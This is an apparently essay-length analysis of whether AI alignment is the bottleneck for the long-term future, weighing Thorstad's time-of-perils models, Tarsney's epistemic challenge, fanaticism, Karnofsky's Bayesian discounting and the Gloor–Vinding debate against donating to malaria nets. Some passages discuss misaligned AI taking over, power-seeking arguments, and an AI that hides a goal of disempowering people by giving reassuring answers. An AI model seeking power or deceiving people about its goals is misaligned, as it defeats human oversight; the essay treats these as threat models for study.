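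Ageing research looks most like the search for drugs. A treatment that came ten years earlier could save a great many people now alive, so donors who give those people priority have reason enough to fund the research. But getting the treatment sooner would have little effect on the far future if AI was going to find it anyway. The exception is work that extra intelligence can't speed up, such as a study that follows the same people for 20 years. Starting one now would give later AI systems data that they couldn't otherwise have for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes human preferences, which they expect to arrive late, but they would still like a few people to become experts in them.

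### Alignment as a precondition

A defender of the bottleneck claim can accept all this and reply that the other work is useful only if alignment succeeds. A good space treaty, for example, is no use once a misaligned AI has taken over. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a related argument, that deciding what to align AI with is secondary to learning how to align it. They agree that the choice of what to align AI with depends on knowing how to align it, but deny that this makes the choice unimportant.

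A simple calculation shows when the defender is right. Let a be the probability that superintelligence is aligned, and g the probability that people then use it well. If a good future needs both, its probability is a × g. Raising a by one percentage point adds 0.01 × g, and raising g by one point adds 0.01 × a. Suppose that g is 50%. If a is 10%, raising a by one point does five times as much good as raising g by one point. If a is 90%, raising g does almost twice as much good as raising a. So the reply is persuasive for people who think alignment will probably fail, and it becomes weaker as alignment gets more likely. The other work still has some value in both cases. The best use of money also depends on what each percentage point costs.

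The calculation treats a and g as independent, but the same policies can affect both. Governments that distrust each other may race and neglect safety, so an agreement to share power could make alignment more likely. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but it would make it easier for a few people to take control. A donor who considered only alignment would overlook that risk when evaluating the merger.

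Yudkowsky also argued for putting alignment first because plans that assume AI will improve slowly would fail catastrophically if intelligence jumped suddenly, whereas work done to prepare for a jump would still be useful if progress turned out to be slow. This is a good reason not to neglect alignment, but some other preparations are also useful at either speed. For example, rules against AI-assisted coups are harder to add during a sudden jump than before it.

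The reasoning about drug discovery also applies to alignment. If AI will soon do alignment research much faster than people can, a lot of today's work on controlling distant superintelligences will make little difference. The work most likely to keep its value is work that helps make sure we can trust the AI systems that take over the research, or that helps people check their results. A donor who puts off funding ageing research for this reason should be ready to put off funding some alignment research too.

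## Whether the stakes stay astronomical after allowing for risk and doubt

The seventh premise is that AI safety remains vastly more valuable than causes such as malaria nets, even after allowing for later catastrophes and for doubt about the reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates assume at least 10¹⁴ future lives. Humanity will reach that number only if it survives both AI and the dangers that come after it.

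### Why later danger lowers the value of survival

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) works out how later danger affects the value of preventing extinction now. Its basic model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, treats every century alike. Each is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r, for ever. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

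v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a donor cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So:

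gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

The r cancels because a higher risk gives donors more to prevent but shortens the future in the same proportion. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, the value of one more century.

This result almost eliminates the advantage of AI safety over malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If each century contains ten billion lives and the total risk is 20% per century for ever, survival is worth 5v, or 50 billion lives. The $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 lives per $100. Nets save 0.025 lives per $100, so the advantage of AI safety falls from four thousand to one, even on the restricted estimate, to two to one.

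Thorstad accepts that future lives count as much as present ones and that expected value is the right guide, so defending those assumptions does not answer him. A better reply is that later centuries may be worth more than this one, because people may be happier or more numerous. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by 1% under several assumptions about growth.

| Value of the Nth century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
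|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| N × v | 0.05v | 0.5v | 5v |
| N² × v | 0.45v | 50v | 5,000v |
| N³ × v | 6v | 7,350v | 7.5 million v |

The last row would apply if settlers spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. Growth can make the stakes enormous, but only if the risk is low. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity will probably die out before the valuable centuries arrive. Many longtermists believe both that current risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, but in this model each belief counts against the other.

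### If the danger soon passes

Thorstad thinks the best way to reconcile the two beliefs is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is r this century and then falls to a much lower level, l, for ever. A donor who cuts this century's risk by a fraction f still raises the chance of survival by f × r, but survival is now worth v/l instead of v/r. So:

gain = f × r × v / l

With f = 1%, r = 20% and l = 0.01%, the gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × v / 0.0001, or 20v. Without the fall in risk, the gain would be 0.01v, so the hypothesis makes the same work 2,000 times as valuable.

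It also restores AI safety's advantage over the nets. If each century has ten billion lives and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the expected number of lives after this century's danger is about 10¹⁴. That is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, on which AI safety saves 100 lives per $100. Even this estimate, their most cautious, therefore implies a later risk of roughly 0.01% per century, unless later centuries are much more populous.

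The danger must also pass quickly. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries, the gain from the same 1% cut is 16v. If it lasts ten centuries, the gain is 2.7v, and if it lasts fifty, the gain is about 0.01v again. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger will last only a weekend. If it will last a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

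Several of the usual reasons for expecting a quick fall in existential risk are weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wise enough to handle its technology, but Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would happen or why it would cut risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but a colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Ord puts all natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole.

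Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from engineered diseases and rogue AI come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, because a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And countries may spend far less on safety than the model recommends, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions while the whole world shares the benefit.

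### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

One argument for a time of perils is that superintelligence might end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single power that can manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this argument out because it raises too many questions about AI for a single paper. If the argument is right, a system that turns out well would protect everything that follows, so the bottleneck claim would itself provide the fall in risk that makes its stakes astronomical.

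*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, defends part of this argument. Humanity has to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, so this risk does not return every century. A benign singleton might then neutralise the other existential risks. The reply accepts Thorstad's point that the protection would have to be permanent.

A single controlling system could plausibly provide such protection by inspecting every laboratory and stopping anyone from building a dangerous weapon. Thorstad argues that uniting humanity would not reduce risk enough, but his argument is about motives. A united world government would have 20 times as much reason to prevent a global disaster as a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as much as India or China, which each have more than 15%. A single controlling system would also have the power to stop everyone else,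 and that power matters more than a motive 20 times as strong.

But the system could itself break down, lose control or turn against the people it protects. The chance of that must stay below 0.01% per century to keep the total risk at 0.01%. If the total is 1%, the gain from cutting this century's risk falls from 20v to 0.2v. The methods that could preserve an AI's goals for millions of years might keep the system's own risk below 0.01%, but nobody has tested them over even one century.

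A large fall in risk is harder to explain if there are many rival systems. If ten powers each have a 0.1% chance per century of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another, the total risk is about 1% per century. To bring that down to 0.01%, each would have to be a hundred times safer. AI might help them detect new diseases or verify treaties, and strong defences could make some weapons harmless. But AI would also help them invent new weapons, and each power would still be tempted to leave safety work to the others. Premise 7 is therefore easier to defend if premise 3 is true and one system ends up in control.

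The model also supports work on the period after AI arrives. With r = 20% and l = 0.01%, the whole future is worth 8,000v. Lowering every later century's risk by 1% of its level would add about 81v, four times the gain from cutting this century's risk by the same proportion. If people can now influence how the later world is kept safe, doing so could matter more than slightly improving the chance of surviving the transition.

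Even if the time of perils hypothesis is unlikely, the stakes stay well above those in Thorstad's basic model. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should value the 1% cut at about 2v. At a 1% chance, the cut is worth about 0.2v, still 20 times its value without the hypothesis. To bring the stakes down to the level of his basic model, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is almost certainly false, but he argues only that its defenders have not supported it well.

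### When later events cancel the effect

A donation that saves civilisation from one catastrophe may make little difference in the end, because another catastrophe could destroy it later, or because a new civilisation could have replaced it had it died out. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) includes both possibilities in a model that compares two ways of spending $1 million.

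One way to spend the money is to give it to people in extreme poverty, which Tarsney values at 3,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce existential risk, which raises by p the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now in the part of the universe that people could reach. After that date, events that would cancel the donor's effect occur at an average rate of r per year. The chance that none has happened after t further years is e^(−rt), so the donor's expected effect fades over time. The model multiplies the value of civilisation in each year by this chance, adds up the results over all future years, and multiplies the total by p.

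Tarsney uses deliberately low figures for the long-term option. He supposes that if all of humanity spent 1,000 years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A grant of $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In one version of the model, people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. In the other, they stay on Earth. The table shows how much good the risk grant does for each unit of good done by the cash transfers.

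| Cancelling events per year | If people settle the stars | If people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 111,000 | 0.004 |
| 1 in a million | 158 million | 0.04 |

If people settle the stars, the risk grant does more good when the rate is below 0.000182 a year, or about 1.8% per century. If they stay on Earth, the rate must be below 0.00000004 a year, or about 1 in 250,000 per century. Tarsney finds the first condition plausible but uncertain and the second extremely demanding. A constant risk of 20% per century, as in Thorstad's example, would exceed both limits.

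The Earth-bound result depends heavily on the low value of p. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as it does now, the risk grant would be the better choice at any rate below 0.02 a year. The rate may also differ between projects. Tarsney suggests that later events would cancel reforms to institutions or values more easily than they would cancel the survival of civilisation. If so, that favours preventing extinction over many other ways of helping the far future.

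Uncertainty about the rate changes the comparison even more. Suppose a donor thinks space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If it does happen, the donor sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years, a 1% chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster, and a 1 in a million chance that they surround stars with computers running vast numbers of happy minds. Tarsney calculates that these odds alone make the risk grant at least 14 billion times as good as the cash transfers. A donor who maximises expected value could therefore think each assumption very unlikely and still have to choose the grant.

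If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four are true is 1 in 100 trillion. Even if they are, the grant makes a difference in only about 2 cases in 100 trillion. Tarsney concludes that most of the grant's advantage over the cash transfers could depend on events with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. That probability could also be much higher. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million, and each favourable assumption is more likely than not, a donor would have to ignore outcomes with a total probability of perhaps 1 in 100 million before preferring the cash transfers.

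### Fanaticism

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let tiny chances of vast value decide what to do. In Pascal's mugging, a standard example, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number so large that the expected harm outweighs the $10. If that is a bad reason to hand over the money, a similar calculation may be a bad reason to fund AI safety.

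One reply is to accept fanaticism, because avoiding it also has strange results. Imagine someone who is certain to do a great deal of good. They can multiply the good by ten if they accept a 1% fall in the chance of achieving it, from 100% to 99%, and can then repeat the exchange. Each exchange looks excellent, but after about 2,300 of them, they have swapped a certainty for a 1 in 10 billion chance. To avoid this, they must refuse one of the exchanges even though it looks as good as the one before.

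Another reply is to ignore any chance below some threshold. This works badly when many people contribute to the same goal. On Tarsney's figures, 500 billion grants of $1 million would together raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. If every donor ignored the effect of a single grant as too small, nobody would contribute, and humanity would lose the whole percentage point.

Tarsney prefers a weaker rule called stochastic dominance. It requires people to reject an option if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level, but they need not always maximise expected value. Tarsney argues that because we are very uncertain about how much value the universe contains, the rule still requires us to maximise expected value when the relevant chances are moderate, but often leaves us free to choose when they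 are tiny. He puts the boundary at no more than about 1 in a billion for total utilitarians in ordinary cases, and perhaps much lower. A p of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ may therefore be too small to oblige anyone to fund the risk grant, though they could still choose to.

Supporters of AI safety can also deny that the chances are so small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's p. People wear seat belts on short drives to guard against risks of about that size. The objection from fanaticism is therefore much stronger against estimates that rely on galaxies full of digital minds than against the restricted estimate, which assumes only a long and safe future on Earth.

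### Karnofsky's Bayesian argument

Longtermists may also be calculating expected value wrongly. Holden Karnofsky made this objection in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He compared two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more, because three good reviews could easily be luck.

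A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews at its overall average of 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. He thought donors should treat estimates of charities the same way, starting with a prior (their expectation before seeing the estimate) and moving away from it only as far as the quality of the evidence justifies.

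Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. Suppose the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The best guess is then the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Karnofsky takes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of X whose error also has standard deviation X. The weight on the prior is 1 and the weight on the estimate is 1/X², so:

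adjusted value = (1 × 0 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000 / 1,000,001, or about 0.001. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks only to about 0.1, so the larger and vaguer claim ends up with the smaller value. Karnofsky used this to criticise people who give their own estimate a 99.99% chance of being completely wrong and think they have been cautious. That discount would reduce the estimate of 1,000 to 0.1, which is still a hundred times too high.

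Much of this result comes from the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. With a standard deviation of 1, the curve at 1,000 is about 10^217,000 times lower than at its peak. Anyone who starts with this prior is practically certain that no action could be worth 1,000, and a rough estimate cannot change their mind.

Suppose instead that the prior gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the action is worth 1,000 and otherwise puts its value at 0. The same rough estimate is 1.65 times as likely if the true value is 1,000 as if it is 0. The estimate therefore raises the chance of 1,000 to about 1.65 in 10,000, which makes the expected value 0.165. That is far below 1,000 but 165 times Karnofsky's answer. If the probability of larger values falls no faster than the values grow, making the claim ten times larger no longer lowers the action's expected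 value.

In the comments on the post, Toby Ord objected that normal and log-normal priors are wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that a prior of this kind is more reasonable in such cases than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument does not depend on it. He was right that rough estimates deserve a discount, but the formula does not show how large the discount should be for AI safety. A prior drawn from ordinary life would also have wrongly implied that no decision Kennedy made in 1962 could affect hundreds of millions of people.

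The adjustment becomes smaller as evidence improves. In 2011, Amodei wrote that most of the extreme threats people discussed were poorly understood and relatively far off, so donors would learn little from a detailed calculation. People know much more about AI now, which justifies a smaller adjustment to estimates of its near-term dangers. But evidence about today's systems barely reduces the uncertainty about how many people will be alive in a million years.

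### Doubts about the danger from AI

The gain from AI safety also depends on how dangerous AI is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines a common argument that AI will disempower humanity. According to this argument, power is useful for almost any goal, so many AI systems will try to get it. The paper's reply is that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Its author, Thorstad, would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Similarly, an AI system with some interest in power would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted so much power that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

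Alex Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument mathematically by proving that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting people shut it down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* answers with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland offers enough options, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. So either developers can easily make AI safe by adding a Dreamland, or counting possible rewards is a poor guide to what real systems will do. The second seems more likely, since developers do not choose rewards at random.

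The paper's evidence about real systems is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a language model need not take a badly worded goal literally. But GPT-4o was answering a hypothetical question, and a system can describe good conduct without following it. A system with the goal of disempowering people would have reason to give the same answer.

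Suppose these doubts lower someone's estimate of AI risk this century from 10% to 0.1%, and the time of perils hypothesis is true with l = 0.01%. Cutting AI risk by 1% would then gain 0.1v instead of 10v. If v is ten billion lives per century, that is still a billion lives, so AI safety could fall behind pandemic prevention but stay far ahead of malaria nets. If the time of perils hypothesis is also false, and the total risk from all causes is 20% in every century, the gain is only 500,000 lives. The case for putting the far future ahead of poverty and global health is therefore much weaker if AI risk is this low and the hypothesis is false.

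The doubts are also connected. If Thorstad is right that explosive self-improvement is poorly supported, superintelligence may arrive much later than proponents of the idea expect. AI would then be less of a threat this century, but also less likely to end the time of perils soon.

### If the risk to living people is high enough

Some people put the risk from AI so high that they could make reducing it a priority even if they ignored the far future. Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, reports two such estimates. Ord gives about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Yudkowsky puts the chance that superintelligence will wipe out humanity above 95%, because he doubts that developers can give such a system goals compatible with human survival.

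At these levels of risk, saving people alive today is enough to justify a great deal of spending on AI safety. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and that $1 billion averts 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. At Ord's 10%, the money saves eight million people in expectation, at $125 each. At 95%, it saves 76 million, at about $13 each. Malaria nets cost about $4,000 per life saved. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 0.1%, AI safety would cost $12,500 per life, and the nets would do more good. The two cost the same per life when the risk from AI is about 0.3%.

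This comparison doesn't assume a time of perils, space settlement or a tiny chance of vast value. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth funding just for its benefits to people alive today. But the comparison depends on the guess that $1 billion averts 1% of the risk. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky might doubt that alignment research could achieve even that, and might prefer to pay for efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The comparison also assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, whereas some existential catastrophes would leave people alive but powerless.

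A high enough risk would therefore make AI safety urgent even if humanity were certain to die out in 2200. This urgency would not support the bottleneck claim, because there would then be no far future for the first superintelligence to determine.

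## How the claim changes the ranking of interventions

Few donors are certain that all seven premises are true, or that any one of them is false. A donor who gives the bottleneck claim a 20% chance still has to choose between alignment and other causes. The right choice depends on what each would achieve if the claim is true and if it is false.

### A rule for comparing two options

Suppose the donor can spend a fixed sum on alignment (A) or on better institutions (B), such as laws and treaties about how people use AI. Let p be the probability that one AI decides the future. S1 is the value at stake if it does, and S0 is the value at stake if it doesn't. A1 and A0 are the fractions of those stakes that the money would secure through alignment in each case, and B1 and B0 are the fractions it would secure through institutions. Alignment has an expected gain of p × S1 × A1 + (1 − p) × S0 × A0,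 and the formula for institutions is the same with B in place of A. Alignment therefore does more good if:

p × S1 × (A1 − B1) > (1 − p) × S0 × (B0 − A0)

The left side is alignment's advantage if one AI decides the future, multiplied by the chance that one does. The right side is institutions' advantage if no single AI decides the future, multiplied by the chance that none does.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that, in billionths of the stakes, A1 = 5, A0 = 1, B1 = 0.5 and B0 = 3. Alignment then achieves ten times as much as institutions if one AI decides the future, and a third as much if none does. With equal stakes, the rule becomes 4.5p > 2(1 − p), so alignment is the better choice when p is above 31%.

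| Invented assumption | Alignment does more good if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal stakes in both cases | 31% |
| S0 is a tenth of S1 | 4% |
| Equal stakes, with a one-in-four chance of picking the right system (A1 = 1.25) | 73% |
| S0 is a tenth of S1, with a one-in-four chance of picking the right system | 21% |

A donor who puts p at 20% should fund alignment only if the stakes are much higher with a single AI and the donor can be fairly sure of influencing the right one. Two donors who agree about p can therefore disagree about where to give, because they may estimate the stakes or their influence differently.

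### The wager on a single AI

If the stakes are ten times higher with a single AI, a donor could plan only for that case even while thinking it very unlikely. The donor would be making a wager by acting as if the possibility in which their money matters most were true.

The stakes might be higher with a single AI, because competition among many systems would erode most of the future's value whatever donors did. Money might also go further, because a donor's influence would not be spread across many systems. Vinding considers this perhaps the main argument for the wager, but doubts that it works. A donor may have to know in advance which system will rule in order to influence it, and could easily back the wrong one.

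Suppose four companies are equally likely to build the ruling system and the donor's money affects only one of them. The expected effect of alignment in the single-AI case then falls from 5 to 1.25, which gives the 73% threshold in the table. A one-in-four chance may be too optimistic, since the lead among AI companies changes often.

This problem is worst for work inside a single company. A donor who funds a published method doesn't have to predict who will build the ruling system. If the builder has an 80% chance of using the method, A1 is 4 and the threshold is only 36%. But a company in a close race might ignore a method that slowed it down, and the method might not suit a design the company had kept secret.

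Vinding also argues that changing institutions and social values is itself a way to influence the future. A law or a widely shared norm affects many decision-makers at once, so people can have concentrated influence even in a world with no single ruler. Institutions could also shape a single AI, for example by determining who may give it orders. If that raises B1 from 0.5 to 2, the threshold with equal stakes rises from 31% to 40%. If the donor also has only a one-in-four chance of picking the right system, work on institutions does more good however likely a single AI is, because 2 is more than 1.25. But people who work on institutions can also choose the wrong one. For example, a law in one country does little if the ruling system comes from another.

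People sometimes make a similar wager on sudden change because they think more is at stake in a fast transition than in a slow one. Vinding sees no clear reason to believe this. Values could also become locked in during a slow transition, and people trying to influence it might be more likely to succeed and less likely to do harm by accident. So slow scenarios could deserve more attention even if the stakes were the same.

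### Gloor's case for prioritising AI

Lukas Gloor made a fuller argument for focusing on AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Since nobody can predict the coming centuries in detail, he looks for interventions that will keep adapting to events long after the people who set them up have died. Institutions sometimes do this. The founders of the League of Nations failed to prevent another world war, but they contributed to the charter of the United Nations, which still has influence.

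Gloor calls AI the "ultimate lever" because a superintelligence would probably keep its goals more reliably than human leaders or constitutions do, and might stay in control for billions of years. If nobody ever builds one, he expects anything people achieve in the next few decades to fade as societies change or collapse. He therefore describes people's influence on a future without superintelligence as "capped". This is a reason to make S0 small in the rule above.

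The essay also makes an argument based on the importance of reducing suffering. An AI that settled space might use sentient workers without caring how they felt. It might simulate evolution on many planets, repeating millions of years of animal suffering. It might also fight wars with other civilisations. An AI that valued conscious life might create vast numbers of minds without checking whether they were happy. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from a few rare but very bad scenarios, just as a few very large wars cause most war deaths.

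This changes which kinds of AI work look best. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and filled space with machines that felt nothing, Gloor would consider that much better than an outcome with astronomical suffering. Someone who shares this view should worry about alignment that half succeeds, such as an AI that learns to value minds but not their wellbeing. Preventing the worst failures may then matter more than raising the overall chance of success. Gloor also suggests spreading concern for animals and unfamiliar kinds of minds, particularly among people likely to control AI, but warns that this may have no effect if researchers can't give an AI the values they intend.

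Gloor defines AI broadly, including computer copies of human brains and groups of interacting systems, and he leaves open whether altruists should work on alignment or something wider. But his argument about stable goals is most persuasive for a single system with a single set of goals. Vinding, who also wants to reduce suffering, objects that Gloor moves between the general claim that altruists should try to influence a future shaped by information technology and the much narrower claim that they should focus on rapid growth driven mostly by software.

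### Vinding's reply

Vinding answers that human expansion into space could cause all the kinds of suffering that Gloor fears. For example, the United States and China might extend a race for growth into space, and people with advanced tools could settle it about as fast as a rogue AI could. He considers human-led expansion more likely, so he sees no reason to concentrate on the rogue AI. If he is right, S0 is about as large as S1 and the wager is much less appealing.

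Vinding also thinks that outcomes of moderate value may deserve more attention than extreme ones if they are much more likely and easier to influence. Promoting concern for suffering would be useful whether people or AIs settle space, and could also do good in the near future. Religions and political movements have shaped history at least as much as particular technologies, so he argues that changing ideas may be the best way to influence how people use technology. He accepts that changing ideas on a large scale is hard, but says the same of influencing technology.

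Vinding then treats Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and multiplies their probabilities. He guesses that Gloor would put each step at between 93% and 99%, which makes the whole chain 77% likely. Vinding's own figures are much lower and give a probability of 0.00000004. He says the individual numbers are more or less random and only roughly reflect the two men's views. The table uses the chain's probability as p and the earlier invented values for A and B. It shows how much higher the stakes would have to be with a single AI for alignment to be the better choice.

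| Probability of each step | Probability of the whole chain | Stakes needed with a single AI, relative to those without |
|---|---|---|
| 93–99% (Vinding's guess at Gloor's view) | 77% | 0.13 times |
| 75% | 10% | 4 times |
| 50% | 0.4% | About 110 times |
| 1–40% (Vinding) | 0.000004% | About 11 million times |

Vinding argues that even a 10% chance wouldn't justify putting Gloor's scenario above all others. That is true if the stakes are similar with or without a single AI. But if they are more than four times higher with one, alignment would still do more good on these numbers. The ranking therefore depends more on Vinding's claim about human expansion than on his multiplication.

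Another weakness of the multiplication is that it can make almost any forecast look improbable if a critic divides the forecast into enough steps, especially if it could come true in some other way. One AI could decide the future without following every step in Gloor's chain, for example if a government deliberately put a single system in charge.

### What the Greaves–MacAskill figure includes

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which puts AI safety far ahead of malaria nets, covers more than alignment. They worry that an AI might improve itself and take over, or that an authoritarian country might use superintelligence to dominate the world and then hand control to an AI with its leader's goals. They describe both technical research on making AI do what its makers intend and policy work on cooperation between countries and companies. The estimate that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes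 doesn't separate the technical work from the policy work.

The figure therefore supports working on AI in general, but it doesn't rank alignment above AI governance. Suppose authoritarian rule accounts for half the risk and alignment does nothing to prevent it. If $1 billion spent on alignment averts 1% of the other half, the restricted estimate for AI safety falls from 100 lives per $100 to 50. That is still 2,000 times as many as the nets save, but policy work could save just as many for the same money.

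The comparison with nets also omits any effect the nets have on later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill accept that nets could turn out to be the best way to help the far future, but they think it unlikely. On their figures, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a trillion. Suppose $100 spent on nets lowers it by a thousandth as much, perhaps because healthier countries govern themselves better. On the main estimate, the nets would then save a billion future lives per $100, and AI safety's advantage would fall from forty trillion to a thousand. AI safety would still be far ahead, but mistakes in the other numbers could much more easily reverse the ranking.

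### Karnofsky's objections to the Singularity Institute

A donor can accept the case for AI safety but reject the plan of the particular people who would receive the money. In his 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky explained why he didn't recommend donating to the institute, whose early alignment programme had called for AI with stable, benevolent motivations. He argued that a system built to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous, because a mistake in the goal or the design could be disastrous. On this argument, A1 in the rule above might even be negative.

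Karnofsky also thought the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as Google Maps displays a route, and the user decides whether to follow it. If developers built very capable systems that worked like this, people could keep making the decisions and might not need the institute's theory of friendly goals. He also thought the institute's work would matter only if a long series of claims about AI turned out to be true, which he considered unlikely, and he had doubts about how well the institute was run.

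The argument about tools looks weaker now that companies sell agents that act with little supervision. The argument about mistakes still gives donors a reason to prefer systems that people can correct over systems that must have perfect goals from the start. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which Greaves and MacAskill described in 2021 as the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus.

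### What rises when a premise fails

A donor who rejects one of the seven premises doesn't have to abandon AI. Different failures favour different causes.

| Premise that fails | Causes that rise | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A near-best future needs superintelligence | AI governance, especially limits on building it; biosecurity | People could refuse to build superintelligence and concentrate on surviving other dangers |
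| 2. Progress accelerates sharply | AI governance; values and institutions; saving for later | People would have time to correct early systems, and later donors could still influence the outcome |
| 3. One system ends up in control | AI governance; limits on concentrated power; values and institutions | The future would depend on rules among many systems, or on the people who own them |
| 4. Early choices last | Global health; biosecurity; saving for later | Most early influence would fade, but people alive today would still benefit and later generations would face important choices of their own |
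| 5. Outcomes are all or nothing | Values and institutions; limits on concentrated power; digital minds | People could improve futures of middling value |
| 6. Other problems can wait | Biosecurity; limits on concentrated power; digital minds | Some decisions would come before aligned superintelligence could help |
| 7. The stakes stay astronomical | Global health; biosecurity | Benefits to people alive today would count for much more in the comparison |

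If any of the first three premises is false, p, the probability that one AI decides the future, is lower. If premise 5 or 6 is false, institutions could do more good even if one AI does decide it. If that good, B1, rose from 0.5 to 6, for instance, a donor who put p at 100% would still do better to spend everything on institutions that affect who will control the AI.

If premise 4 or 7 fails, S1 and S0 can shrink together. This makes little difference to the choice between alignment and institutions, but global health could then overtake both. AI safety could still rank above global health, because it would save lives more cheaply than malaria nets if the danger to people alive today is high enough.

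The value of saving money to spend later depends on how long people will be able to influence the far future. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a long-term fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. If the fund earned 5% a year after inflation and had a 1% chance each year of the wrong people taking control of it, $100 would grow to an expected $217 after 20 years. Waiting would then be worthwhile if a dollar spent in 20 years could do at least 46% as much good as a dollar spent now. But if there were a 50% chance that one AI would already have determined the far future by then, the expected amount that could still influence it would be only about $108.

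Greaves and MacAskill also suggest funding research into which long-term projects work best. A donor who can't choose between rows of the table might start with that research, provided that the answers come in time to inform the decisions.

### Neglectedness and diminishing returns

The rule compares what a fixed sum would achieve through each option, which changes as other people give. Donors usually take the best opportunities first, so each further donation tends to achieve less. This is why donors ask how neglected a cause is as well as how important it is.

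NASA spent $71 million on the Spaceguard Survey, which found most of the large asteroids near Earth. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that each $100 saved 500 million future lives. Finding the remaining giant asteroids could cost up to $1.2 billion and would save only about 300,000 lives per $100. Asteroid detection became roughly 1,700 times less cost-effective because most of it was already done.

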